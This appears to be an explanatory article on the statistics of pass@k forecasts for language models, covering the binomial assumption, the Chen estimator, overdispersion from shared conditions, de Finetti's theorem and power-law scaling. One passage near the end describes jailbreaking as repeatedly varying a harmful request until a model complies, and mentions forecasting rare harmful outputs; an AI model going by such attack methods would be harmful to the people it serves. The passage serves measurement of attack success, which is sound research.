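# Correlated attempts and overdispersion in pass@k forecasts

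## What pass@k forecasts assume about repeated attempts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can end differently. Evaluators therefore run models several times on each programming or mathematics problem and check whether any run succeeds. An attempt (also called a sample, rollout or completion) is one run of a model on one problem, scored as a success or a failure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and evaluators usually report its average over a set of problems.

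In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Measuring pass@k directly takes at least k attempts per problem, which gets expensive when k is as large as 10,000. A large-k forecast is meant to avoid that expense by estimating pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts observed per problem.

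The usual pass@k forecast assumes that attempts are independent and share one success rate, so that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Real attempts can violate this binomial assumption. For example, success counts may vary more than they would under a binomial distribution, which statisticians call overdispersion.

### From one success rate to pass@k

Write p for the success rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds on a given problem under stated conditions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the standard formula in three steps. Pass@k is one minus the probability that all k attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, that probability is the product of the k separate failure probabilities. If they also share one rate, every factor in the product is 1 − p, and so

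pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model succeeds on 10 of 1,000 attempts at a problem. The observed success rate is 0.01, so the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, and the forecast for pass@500 is 0.993. This forecast is uncertain partly because of sampling error. If the true rate were 0.005, 1,000 attempts would still produce 10 or more successes about 3% of the time, but pass@500 would be 0.918. Estimating the rate from more attempts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors caused by false assumptions in the formula.

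For a set of problems, each with its own p, the formula becomes

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where E stands for the average over problems. Each problem goes through the formula at its own rate and the averaging comes afterwards. The order matters, as three of the problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples show. Codex's success rates on them were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
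|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Problem with p = 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Problem with p = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |
| Formula applied to the mean rate | 0.358 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

In the last row, averaging the rates first gives 0.988 at k = 10, but the correct value is 0.631. In effect, this counts the easy problem's surplus successes toward the hard one. Because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, this shortcut never gives a value below the true average, and it gives a higher one whenever the rates differ and k is more than 1.

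### Estimating pass@k from a count

In practice nobody knows p. Kulal and colleagues, whose 2019 work on turning pseudocode into programs used the measure before Codex, made k attempts per problem and reported the fraction of problems with at least one success. That is unbiased but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c successes, and for k up to 100 computed

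1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all size-k subsets of the observed attempts that contain no success.

If two of five attempts succeed and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Putting the observed success rate of 0.4 into the formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This number is lower because the formula assumes drawing with replacement, so the same failed attempt can fill both places in a pair. Chen and colleagues found that this plug-in method consistently underestimates pass@k, and that a small gap remains even when n is more than five times k.

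With 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, the unbiased estimator gives a pass@500 of 0.999, while the plug-in formula gives 0.993. If the true success rate is 0.01, the true pass@500 is 0.993, so the unbiased estimate is too high in this evaluation. Another 1,000 attempts might bring only 5 successes and an estimate of 0.969. The estimator is unbiased because its estimates average 0.993 over all such evaluations.

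### The assumptions, taken separately

The formula depends on three assumptions about the attempts, plus a fourth if the forecaster pools problems. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Attempts on a problem share one success rate. The rate belongs to a whole set-up and not just to a model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, fix the prompt, the rule for random word choice, the resource limit, the method of extracting an answer and the scorer before they define p at all. Change one of these and p may change too. For agents, which act through software tools, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also hold fixed the surrounding program and the environment. Unequal rates do little harm on their own, so long as the attempts stay independent. If 250 attempts have a rate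 of 0.02 and another 250 have no chance, pass@500 is 0.994, almost what the mean rate of 0.01 would give.

2. Attempts are independent given that rate. Once p is known, the outcome of one attempt must carry no information about the next. Now suppose that some state of the server, fixed for a whole batch (a group of attempts on one problem under the same shared conditions), sets the rate to 0.02 or to zero with even odds. A single attempt still succeeds with probability 0.01. But half of all batches are hopeless, and pass@500 within a batch is 0.50. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general direction: hidden variation shared between attempts can only lower the chance of at least one success, compared with independent attempts at the same average rate. It names prompt templates and cache state among the things that agent runs may share. Independence also fails when a model learns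 from its earlier tries. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explicitly exclude methods such as self-reflection and code repair guided by error messages.

3. Future attempts resemble those tested. A count describes what happened, and a forecast applies it to attempts that nobody has made yet. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, illustrates the difference with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting Gemini fully passed 19 of the tasks at least once, which is simply a fact about those runs. To read repeated-attempt figures as probabilities for fresh attempts, according to *Bank-World*, one needs independent, identically distributed attempts given the task and a fixed configuration. (It attaches the condition to the chance that k attempts all succeed, but the reasoning is the same for at least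 one.)

4. If one pooled rate stands in for many problems, all the problems are equally hard. This is the error in the last row of the table. Milletarì and Kundu recommend computing the estimate for each task and only then averaging.

A smooth curve for a single problem is weak evidence that the attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for any problem with both successes and failures, the Chen estimate at one k determines the estimate at every larger k. For a given n, the whole curve depends only on the number of successes, c. When k is small compared with n, the estimated probability that all k attempts fail therefore drops roughly exponentially, even if all the successes came in consecutive attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues observed exponential curves for individual problems, including 128 mathematics problems, but curves computed from counts alone would look that way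 whether or not the attempts were independent.

### Why forecasting needs more than direct estimation

For k up to n, the Chen estimator does not need the binomial assumption. The attempts only have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Every subset of k attempts then has the same probability of containing only failures. The estimator's fraction is the share of these subsets that contain only failures, so its expected value is that probability, even if the probability differs from (1 − p)^k. The proof by Chen and colleagues starts from a binomial count and covers the special case where the probability equals (1 − p)^k.

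The estimate then applies only to k attempts from the same batch. In the server example, the batch-by-batch estimates average out to 0.50, which is correct for 500 attempts in one batch. If a user instead spreads the 500 attempts over 500 separate server states, the correct value is 0.993.

The estimator is undefined for k greater than n, since 1,001 attempts cannot be chosen from 1,000. A forecaster must therefore assume how unobserved attempts relate to observed ones, and exchangeability within the observed batch is not enough. Suppose a procedure puts exactly one success, at a random position, into every batch of ten attempts. The ten are exchangeable, and pass@k is k/10 for every k up to 10, but this does not determine how an eleventh attempt would behave. If the sequence could continue forever and remain exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem would apply, and the attempts would behave like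 independent draws given some rate, possibly a random one. Singh and Singh point out that finite exchangeability does not guarantee this.

Even if attempts are independent and succeed at a fixed rate, pass@k is hard to forecast when successes are rare. After 1,000 attempts with no success, the Chen estimate is 0 at every k where it can be computed, but as Milletarì and Kundu note, this does not mean the true rate is zero. A problem with p = 0.0005 has a pass@10,000 of 0.993, yet about 61% of the time it yields no success in 1,000 attempts. A forecaster who sees only those failures cannot distinguish it from an impossible problem, whose pass@10,000 is 0.

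Adding more problems to the test doesn't fully make up for having too few attempts at each one. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of a million problems and 10% succeed. Pass@10 is 0.651 if every problem has a success rate of 0.1, but 0.1 if the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both cases produce the same data, however many problems there are. Singh and Singh prove the general result. With n attempts per problem, the distribution of success counts determines the averages across problems of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is a problem's success rate. Pass@k depends on powers up to p^k, so when k is greater than n, some of the averages it needs are missing and, except in special cases, a range of pass@k values fits the data equally well.

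Singh and Singh used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate how precisely fewer attempts can determine pass@k. In the records for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model, on 128 mathematics problems, pass@1,000 was about 0.933. With only 16 attempts per problem, an evaluator with an unlimited supply of problems of the same mix of difficulty could establish only that pass@1,000 was between 0.832 and 0.999. With 64 attempts per problem, the range of possible values narrowed to 0.932–0.934. The width of the range also depends on the benchmark, and these calculations assume that attempts on each problem are independent.

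Forecasters use a model to extend pass@k beyond the n attempts sampled per problem. Some estimate pass@k for each k up to n, fit a simple curve to those values, often a power law, and extend it to larger k. Others use a beta-binomial fit, which assumes that the success rate p varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. Kazdan and colleagues use the same formula to forecast rare harmful outputs, counting each such output as a "success". In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast similar risks for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes queries for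 which harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more attempts, so zero counts are a problem for these forecasts.

A beta-binomial fit lets problems differ in difficulty, which removes the pooling assumption but keeps the other three. Kazdan and colleagues still treat the number of successes on each problem as binomial, with independent draws at a fixed success rate. Forecasters can check their model against new data, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets up a demanding check of this kind. It fits models to 256 attempts per problem, records the fits, and only then draws 4,096 fresh attempts on 700 hard problems. This can expose a wrong assumption about how difficulty varies across problems. But if the fresh attempts run under the same prompt and server conditions as the old ones, the check can't show what will happen when those conditions change.

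## Overdispersion, correlation and hidden shared conditions

In the previous section's server example, a hidden condition lowered pass@k because a whole batch shared it. Prompt wording can have the same effect, depending on how the evaluator assigns it. Suppose a problem has two wordings whose success rates match those of the two server states, 0.02 for wording A and 0 for wording B. The evaluator plans 100 attempts and either tosses a coin once to choose the wording for the whole batch or tosses it again before each attempt. The mean success rate is 0.01 either way, but the chance of at least one success is 0.434 with a single toss and 0.634 with 100 tosses.

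### How correlation changes the spread of a count

K is the number of successes in a batch of n attempts, and s is the mean success rate, averaged over the conditions that might occur. If K were binomial, its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) would be ns(1 − s). K is overdispersed if its variance is larger than this and underdispersed if it is smaller. K's variance measures how much K would differ between repetitions of the whole batch, including the coin tosses.

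The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly attempts in the same group, here a batch, tend to succeed or fail together. If each success is scored as 1 and each failure as 0, ρ is the ordinary correlation between the scores of two attempts in the same batch. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if the attempts in each batch all succeed or all fail.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the variance of K from ρ in a few lines. A single attempt has variance s(1 − s). Two attempts in the same batch have covariance ρs(1 − s), by the definition of correlation. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

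Var(K) = ns(1 − s) + n(n − 1)ρs(1 − s) = ns(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The term comes from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews in one home provide less information than ten in separate homes. If some pairs of attempts are more strongly correlated than others, the equation still holds with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs.

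Now suppose that a hidden condition sets one success rate, θ, for the whole batch, and that the attempts are independent once θ is known. Two attempts then both succeed with probability θ², which averages E[θ²] over the possible conditions. Their covariance is E[θ²] − s², and this is the variance of θ. Dividing by s(1 − s) gives

ρ = Var(θ) / [s(1 − s)].

In the example with a single toss, θ is 0.02 or 0 with equal probability, so Var(θ) is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.0001/0.0099, or 1/99. With 100 attempts, the design effect is 1 + 99/99 = 2. The variance of K is therefore 1.98, twice the binomial value of 0.99.

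A correlation of about 0.01 is nearly negligible between two attempts, but the design effect multiplies it by n − 1, so 10,000 attempts in one batch would have a design effect of 102. Large-k forecasts mostly matter for problems with low success rates, where ρ within a batch has to be small because it cannot exceed the maximum value of θ. A small ρ is therefore not evidence that a hidden condition is harmless.

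Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would estimate s equally well. In the example, 100 attempts have an effective sample size of 50, and 10,000 attempts have one of only 98. The ceiling as n grows is 1/ρ, which is 99 here. All the attempts in a batch share one coin toss, so extra attempts only improve the estimate of the rate under the wording it selected. Even with unlimited attempts, the estimate of s would have a standard error of 0.01, as large as s itself. Effective sample size applies to estimates of the mean rate, and substituting it for k in the pass@k formula generally gives a wrong answer.

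The value of ρ also depends on the group. Imagine a benchmark on which half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, with independent attempts at each problem. For batches on a given problem, ρ is 0. But if someone picks a problem at random and makes two attempts at it, a success on the first suggests that the problem is easy, which makes a second success more likely. With the problem as the group, ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Bay and Yearick combine both kinds of dependence in one equation,

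ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w,

where ρ_b comes from differences between problems and ρ_w from whatever attempts at one problem share beyond the problem itself. They assume that ρ_w is the same for every problem. In the records they analyse, ρ_b is large and ρ_w is close to zero.

### De Finetti's theorem and negative correlation

The formula for ρ assumed that all attempts in a batch share a hidden success rate. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks because of a theorem Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. Any sequence of successes and failures that could continue forever and remain exchangeable behaves as if a success rate θ were drawn at random once and every attempt then succeeded independently with probability θ. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) states that only one distribution of θ fits a given sequence.

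The probability of a particular sequence with c successes in n attempts is E[θ^c (1 − θ)^(n − c)]. Ordinary independent attempts are the special case in which θ has a single possible value. The formula is the same whether θ reflects the prompt wording, the state of a server or several such things at once, so the theorem doesn't identify a cause.

It follows that attempts in such a sequence cannot be negatively correlated. In *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Kerns and Székely (2006) prove this by showing that the covariance between two attempts equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. They also give an argument that does not assume a hidden rate. The variance of K cannot be negative, so 1 + (n − 1)ρ cannot be negative, and ρ must be at least −1/(n − 1). This lower limit is −1 for two attempts and −1/9 for ten, and it rises toward 0 as n grows. Kerns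 and Székely calculate that an exchangeable sequence with ρ = −0.01 can have at most 100 members (101 if K never varies).

A finite batch can therefore have negative correlation, provided that the batch can't be extended indefinitely. The procedure from the previous section that puts exactly one success into every ten attempts is an extreme case, where K is always 1 and ρ is −1/9. Gavalakis and colleagues use a smaller example, which they credit to the statistician Persi Diaconis, in which exactly one of two attempts succeeds and each is equally likely to be the one. No hidden rate θ can produce this, because θ would always have to be 0 to rule out two successes and always have to be 1 to rule out two failures.

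Something similar could happen in an evaluation that prevents a model from repeating itself. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, the model guesses blindly, and the software rejects any option the model has already tried. Exactly one of four attempts is then correct, so ρ is −1/3 and pass@4 is 1. With four independent guesses, pass@4 would be 0.684.

If the observed attempts are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence, a hidden rate describes them well even when the sequence is finite. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves that, for successes and failures, the probability of any event involving k out of n exchangeable attempts differs by at most 2k/n from its value under some distribution of hidden rates. For 10 attempts out of 1,000, the difference is at most 0.02. The bound is useful only when k is much smaller than n, but a large-k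 forecast needs k larger than n.

A forecaster who fits a beta-binomial model therefore also assumes that each observed group of attempts could be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence, and that the hidden rates follow a beta distribution. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) describes both assumptions as critical and impossible to verify. The paper also notes that one form of the beta-binomial model permits small negative correlations, which no hidden rate could produce. The first assumption is easier to defend for a language model than for many other subjects, because an evaluator can in principle keep running the model under the same conditions for as long as the budget allows, whereas a family has a limited number of children. The assumption of a beta distribution has no comparable justification.

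### Three ways to assign a condition

In a third version of the two-wording example, the evaluator skips the coin and makes exactly 50 attempts with each wording. All three versions have a mean success rate of 0.01, so the expected number of successes in 100 attempts is one.

| How the evaluator assigns wordings | Variance of K | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| One toss for the whole batch | 1.98 | 0.434 |
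| A new toss for each attempt | 0.99 | 0.634 |
| 50 attempts with each wording | 0.98 | 0.636 |

With one toss, the batch's expected count is 2 under wording A and 0 under wording B, and the variance of these two values is 1. The count also has a binomial variance of 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96 under wording A and 0 under wording B, which averages 0.98. The total variance is therefore 1.98. Half the batches get wording A and produce at least one success with probability 0.867. The rest never produce one, so pass@100 is 0.867 / 2 ≈ 0.43.

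With a new toss for each attempt, an attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting wording A and then a 0.02 chance of succeeding, so its overall success rate is 0.01. The attempts share only the problem and the two possible wordings, so they are independent and K is exactly binomial. Someone who saw only the successes and failures could not tell that there were two wordings. A varying success rate therefore causes overdispersion only when attempts share the variation.

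Assigning exactly 50 attempts to each wording lowers the variance of K by 0.01, to 0.98. When each attempt's wording is tossed for separately, the number of attempts that get wording A has a variance of 25. Each of those attempts adds 0.02 to the expected count, so the tosses add 25 × 0.02² = 0.01 to the variance of K.

The same reduction happens whenever independent attempts have unequal rates and a fixed mean. An attempt with rate p has variance p − p². Because the mean is fixed, the rates always add up to ns, so the variance of K is ns minus the sum of the squared rates. Malva, Mendonça and colleagues use this expression in *Dispersion Index, Panjer Stopped Sums, and Variance of Mixtures* to show that the variance is greatest when all the rates are equal, because equal rates have the smallest sum of squares. Nedelman and Wallenius (1986) report in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising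 Variances, and Jensen's Inequality* that many textbook authors have called the result surprising. Presumably people expect more varied rates to make the total more variable.

If Var(θ) stands for the variance of the success rate across conditions, the general formulas are:

- shared by the batch: ns(1 − s) + n(n − 1)Var(θ)
- drawn afresh for each attempt: ns(1 − s)
- assigned in fixed proportions: ns(1 − s) − nVar(θ)

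The excess variance from sharing grows roughly with the square of n, but the reduction from fixed proportions grows only in proportion to n. Overdispersion can therefore become very large in a large batch, while underdispersion of this kind stays at the same percentage of the binomial variance. That percentage is small when success rates are low, about 1% in the example. In the extreme case where wording A always succeeds and wording B always fails, the variance of K over 100 attempts is 2,500 with a single toss, 25 with repeated tosses and 0 with a fixed split.

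A fixed split also gives a realistic example of negative correlation. If the evaluator shuffles the order of the 100 attempts and doesn't record which wording each one used, the attempts are exchangeable. If one attempt succeeded, it must have used wording A, so only 49 of the other 99 attempts used that wording. The correlation between attempts is about −0.0001. It can be negative because the batch has a fixed quota, which prevents it from being extended forever.

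Real evaluations may fall between one toss for all the attempts and one toss per attempt. Suppose the evaluator makes the 100 attempts in ten batches of ten and tosses the coin once per batch. The n in the design effect is now the batch size, so the design effect is 1 + 9/99, or 1.09. The variance of the total count is 1.08 and the chance of at least one success is 0.617. Splitting the attempts into ten batches recovers over 90% of the loss in pass@100 caused by using a single toss, without changing the wordings or the number of attempts.

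Statisticians studied these cases long before language models existed. Wilhelm Lexis (1837–1914), a German statistician, worked with population figures and concluded that social data seldom, if ever, behave like random draws from one stable distribution. Heiss, in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, describes the classification that grew out of this work. In a Bernoulli series, the underlying probability never changes. In a Lexis series, the probability is constant within each sample but differs between samples, as when each batch uses a single wording, and the counts are overdispersed. *The Lexis Theory* (Rietz, 2013) defines a Poisson series as one in which the probability varies from trial to trial within a set, but every set contains the same probabilities. The fixed split is a Poisson series, and its counts are underdispersed. Heiss considers the Poisson series much less realistic than the other two.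 That may be right for births and deaths, but an evaluator can create one by using every wording equally often.

### Why a shared condition lowers pass@k

The previous section mentioned a theorem from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* about hidden variation that attempts share. Its full statement has two parts. If k attempts share a hidden rate θ with mean s, and are independent once θ is known, then

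pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − s)^k

and

P(all k attempts succeed) = E[θ^k] ≥ s^k.

For k ≥ 2, equality holds only if θ is constant. When θ varies, sharing a condition therefore makes it more likely that all k attempts fail, and also more likely that all k succeed, than if the attempts were independent with the same mean rate.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. A convex function is one whose graph curves upward, so that the graph never goes below any of its tangent lines. For k of at least 2, the function f(θ) = (1 − θ)^k is convex between 0 and 1. Draw its tangent at the mean rate s. For every possible θ,

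(1 − θ)^k ≥ (1 − s)^k + f′(s)(θ − s),

where f′(s) is the slope of the tangent. Now average both sides over θ. The last term disappears because θ − s averages zero, which leaves E[(1 − θ)^k] ≥ (1 − s)^k. Subtracting both sides from one gives the result for pass@k. The function θ^k is convex as well, and the same steps prove the second part.

Since E[θ²] = s² + Var(θ), sharing lowers pass@2 by exactly Var(θ) and raises the chance of two successes by the same amount. In the two-wording example, pass@2 falls from 0.0199 to 0.0198, and the chance of two successes doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Sharing lowers pass@100 much more, from 0.634 to 0.434.

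The theorem compares situations with the same mean rate, so it does not show that variety is better in itself. An evaluator who knew that wording A was better could use it for every attempt and get a pass@100 of 0.867, higher than with any of the three procedures. The theorem also does not cover fixed proportions, because the attempts then have no common hidden rate. Jensen's inequality applies there in the opposite direction. The logarithm of 1 − p is concave (it curves downward), so for a fixed mean, the product of the attempts' failure probabilities, which is the chance that every attempt fails, is largest when the rates are all equal. This is why the fixed split has a slightly higher pass@100 than repeated tosses, 0.636 compared with 0.634.

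For a shared condition, the mean rate and ρ determine the variance of K but not pass@k, which, as Bay and Yearick note, depends on the whole distribution of θ. Suppose the two wordings are replaced with a continuous range of conditions whose success rates follow a beta distribution, with parameters chosen so that s is still 0.01 and ρ is still 1/99. The variance of K is unchanged for every n, and even a perfect measurement of ρ would not distinguish the two cases. But pass@100 rises from 0.434 to 0.501, and pass@1,000 from 0.500 to 0.907. They rise because half of all conditions make success impossible in the two-wording case, while nearly every condition in the beta case permits it eventually.

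### Similar outputs from independent attempts

Repetition alone is poor evidence that a model's attempts are not independent. Suppose that each attempt independently gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, the correct answer with probability 0.01 and some other wrong answer the rest of the time. Two attempts will both give that particular wrong answer about 90% of the time, and a batch of 100 will contain about 95 copies of it. K is still exactly binomial with a success rate of 0.01, and pass@100 is 0.634, the same as if all the wrong answers had been different.

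Bay and Yearick found a milder version of this in public records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. They measured repetition by the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would give two attempts the same chance of agreeing. The median was about 13. They attribute the repetition to the model's tendency to favor a few answers on each problem, because its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions (they estimate ρ_w at about 0.0007).

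Bay and Yearick write in their conclusion that "the 256 tries per problem reduce to about thirteen". This makes sense for choosing an answer by majority vote, which they are discussing, because the vote settles quickly when only a few answers compete. Replacing 256 with thirteen in a pass@k calculation would be a serious mistake. On a problem with a success rate of 0.01, the probability of at least one success is 0.924 for 256 independent attempts and 0.122 for 13.

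The reverse mistake is also possible. With wording B, a model might produce 100 different wrong answers, each with its own reasoning. They would look independent even though the shared wording caused them all to fail. ρ concerns whether attempts succeed or fail together, which can't be determined from how varied their text is. Independent attempts can also produce identical text. If a server stored one answer and returned it 100 times, the outputs would be identical and ρ would be 1, but independent draws from a model with a strong enough preference for one answer could look the same.

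### What one batch can't reveal

Suppose the single toss selects wording A, and the evaluator, who doesn't know about the toss, sees 2 successes in 100 attempts. The evaluator would naturally conclude that the problem has a success rate of about 0.02. Nothing in the batch contradicts this, because given wording A, the attempts are independent draws with a success rate of 0.02. The batch has the same distribution as one from a problem whose success rate is 0.02 under every wording.

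Splitting the batch does not reveal the effect of wording. If the evaluator divides the 100 attempts into ten groups of ten, all ten groups share the same wording, so their counts will vary just as binomial counts should. Running more attempts doesn't help either. After 10,000 attempts with wording A, the estimated rate would be close to 0.020, with a standard error of 0.0014, but the evaluator would still have no information about wording B. If the toss had selected wording B, all 10,000 attempts would have failed and the problem would have looked impossible.

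Overdispersion is variation in K between batches, so it can't be detected from one batch on one problem, which gives only one value of K. Other faults can be detected within a single batch. If a server deteriorated halfway through, for instance, the successes might cluster in the first half, which would be evidence against exchangeability. But a condition that stays constant throughout the batch can't be distinguished from the problem's own difficulty.

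To detect such a condition, an evaluator needs several batches among which it varies. Two batches may not be enough, since there is an even chance that both get the same wording. With five batches, the chance that all get the same wording is still 1 in 16. Further batches don't help if they all reuse the first one's wording. Bay and Yearick needed five separate sessions to estimate ρ_w. Those sessions used the same model and sampling settings, so their near-zero estimate applies to repeated sessions of that kind and is not evidence about the effect of different prompt wordings.

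Whether a count is overdispersed therefore depends on the range of conditions the forecast is meant to cover. Two users could both see 2 successes in 100 attempts and need different forecasts. If one user will always run wording A, the success rate is 0.02, the binomial assumption holds, and the right forecast for pass@100 is 0.867. If the other user's wording is as uncertain as the coin toss, the right forecast for 100 attempts with one wording is 0.434.

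*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests a simple test for hidden correlation, which has the same limitation. The test compares how often k attempts all succeed with the observed success rate raised to the power k. A large positive gap suggests that the attempts are not independent draws at one rate. With 2 successes in a single batch of 100, only one of the 4,950 possible pairs consists of two successes, a frequency of 0.0002, which is below the squared success rate of 0.0004. A comparison over all size-k subsets of one batch can never produce a positive gap, however strongly the attempts depend on a shared condition. Over many batches with a new toss for each, the frequency of double successes would average 0.0002 and the squared mean rate would be 0.0001, so the gap would appear. Batches from problems of unequal difficulty would also produce a gap, even with no shared conditions, so the evaluator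 has to compare batches on the same problem.

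## Differences in difficulty and systematic model errors

Attempts pooled across different problems can look correlated even when they are independent. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.001 on 90% of problems and 0.5 on the rest, and every attempt is independent. The mean success rate is 0.0509, and using it as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^100 gives a pass@100 of 0.995. But 100 attempts solve a hard problem only 9.5% of the time, while they almost always solve an easy one. The true average pass@100 is therefore 0.9 × 0.095 + 0.1, or 0.186.

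### Why pooled attempts look correlated

Attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, so early results help predict later ones. On a randomly chosen problem from this example, a success on the first attempt raises the next attempt's chance of success from 0.051 to 0.491, while ten failures in a row lower it to about 0.001. Grouping attempts by problem gives a ρ of 0.46. For 100 attempts per problem, the design effect is 47, so the success counts have a standard deviation of about 15 across problems, compared with 2.2 for a binomial count with the same mean.

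The attempts are still independent once the problem is fixed, so averaging each problem's own pass@k gives the right answer at every k.

| k | True average pass@k | Forecast from the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.407 |
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.669 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The true curve rises in two stages. The easy problems bring it to about 0.1 within a few attempts, and the hard ones add little until k reaches the hundreds. Someone who measured pass@k only up to k = 30, where it is 0.127, might conclude that the model had nearly reached its limit. Differences in difficulty can therefore also make forecasts too low, if the forecaster extends the flat part of the curve.

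### How low success rates produce a power law

With many levels of difficulty, the stages blur into a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain its shape. On any one problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet on several benchmarks, the negative logarithm of average pass@k falls much more slowly, as a power law of the form ak^(−b). (When pass@k is close to 1, this negative logarithm is nearly the same as the average chance of failure.)

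The explanation lies in the problems with very low success rates. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems with rates well above 1/k and hardly any of those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with rates below 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is Cp^(b−1), for some constants C and b. Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) when p is small, the average chance of failure for large k is approximately

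∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = CΓ(b)k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and, under mild conditions, its converse, that a power law in average pass@k requires a density of this form near zero.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average chance that all k attempts fail is exactly 1/(k + 1). Reducing that average to 0.1% takes 999 attempts per problem, whereas a single problem with a success rate of 0.5 needs only ten. The average falls even more slowly when b is smaller. Bay and Yearick point out that halving the failure rate means multiplying k by 2^(1/b), which is about ten when b is 0.3. If the model has no chance of solving some share of the problems, average pass@k levels off at one minus that share.

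The power law disappears when there are too few very hard problems. One data set came from jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly varies a harmful request until a model complies, and each compliance counts as a success. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to attackers succeeding on every prompt within the budget, which left no tail of prompts with very low success rates.

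They also use the distribution of success rates to forecast b. Problems with no observed successes have rates too low to measure, but their number still indicates how much of the distribution lies near zero. On synthetic data, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to log(−log(pass@k)) against log(k). The synthetic data followed a power law by construction, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a group of impossible problems.

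Independent attempts can produce a power law, so a power law is not evidence that attempts at the same problem depend on each other. It does not rule out dependence either, because the integral would be the same if p were a hidden rate that differed between batches instead of between problems.

### How much problems differ in practice

Bay and Yearick estimated the between-problem correlation from public records of 10,000 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, sampling error in each problem's success rate is tiny. The records cover two Llama models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

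| Benchmark and model | Mean success rate | ρ, with the problem as the group | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.24–0.54 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.41–0.55 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.54–0.66 |

For estimating a benchmark's mean success rate, repeated attempts at one problem are never worth more than 1/ρ attempts at different problems, which is between 1.6 and 2.5 here. Even ten thousand attempts at one problem give only about as much information as one attempt at each of two problems. The correlation ρ is a poor indicator of how hard a benchmark is. The smaller model has almost the same ρ on both benchmarks, although its mean success rate is nearly three times higher on GSM8K.

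Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, found even stronger correlations on recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing coding. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two versions of the prompt, and submitted all 15,840 responses to the site's official judge. Excluding two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the experimenters' control, the median ρ with the more detailed prompt was 0.744, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

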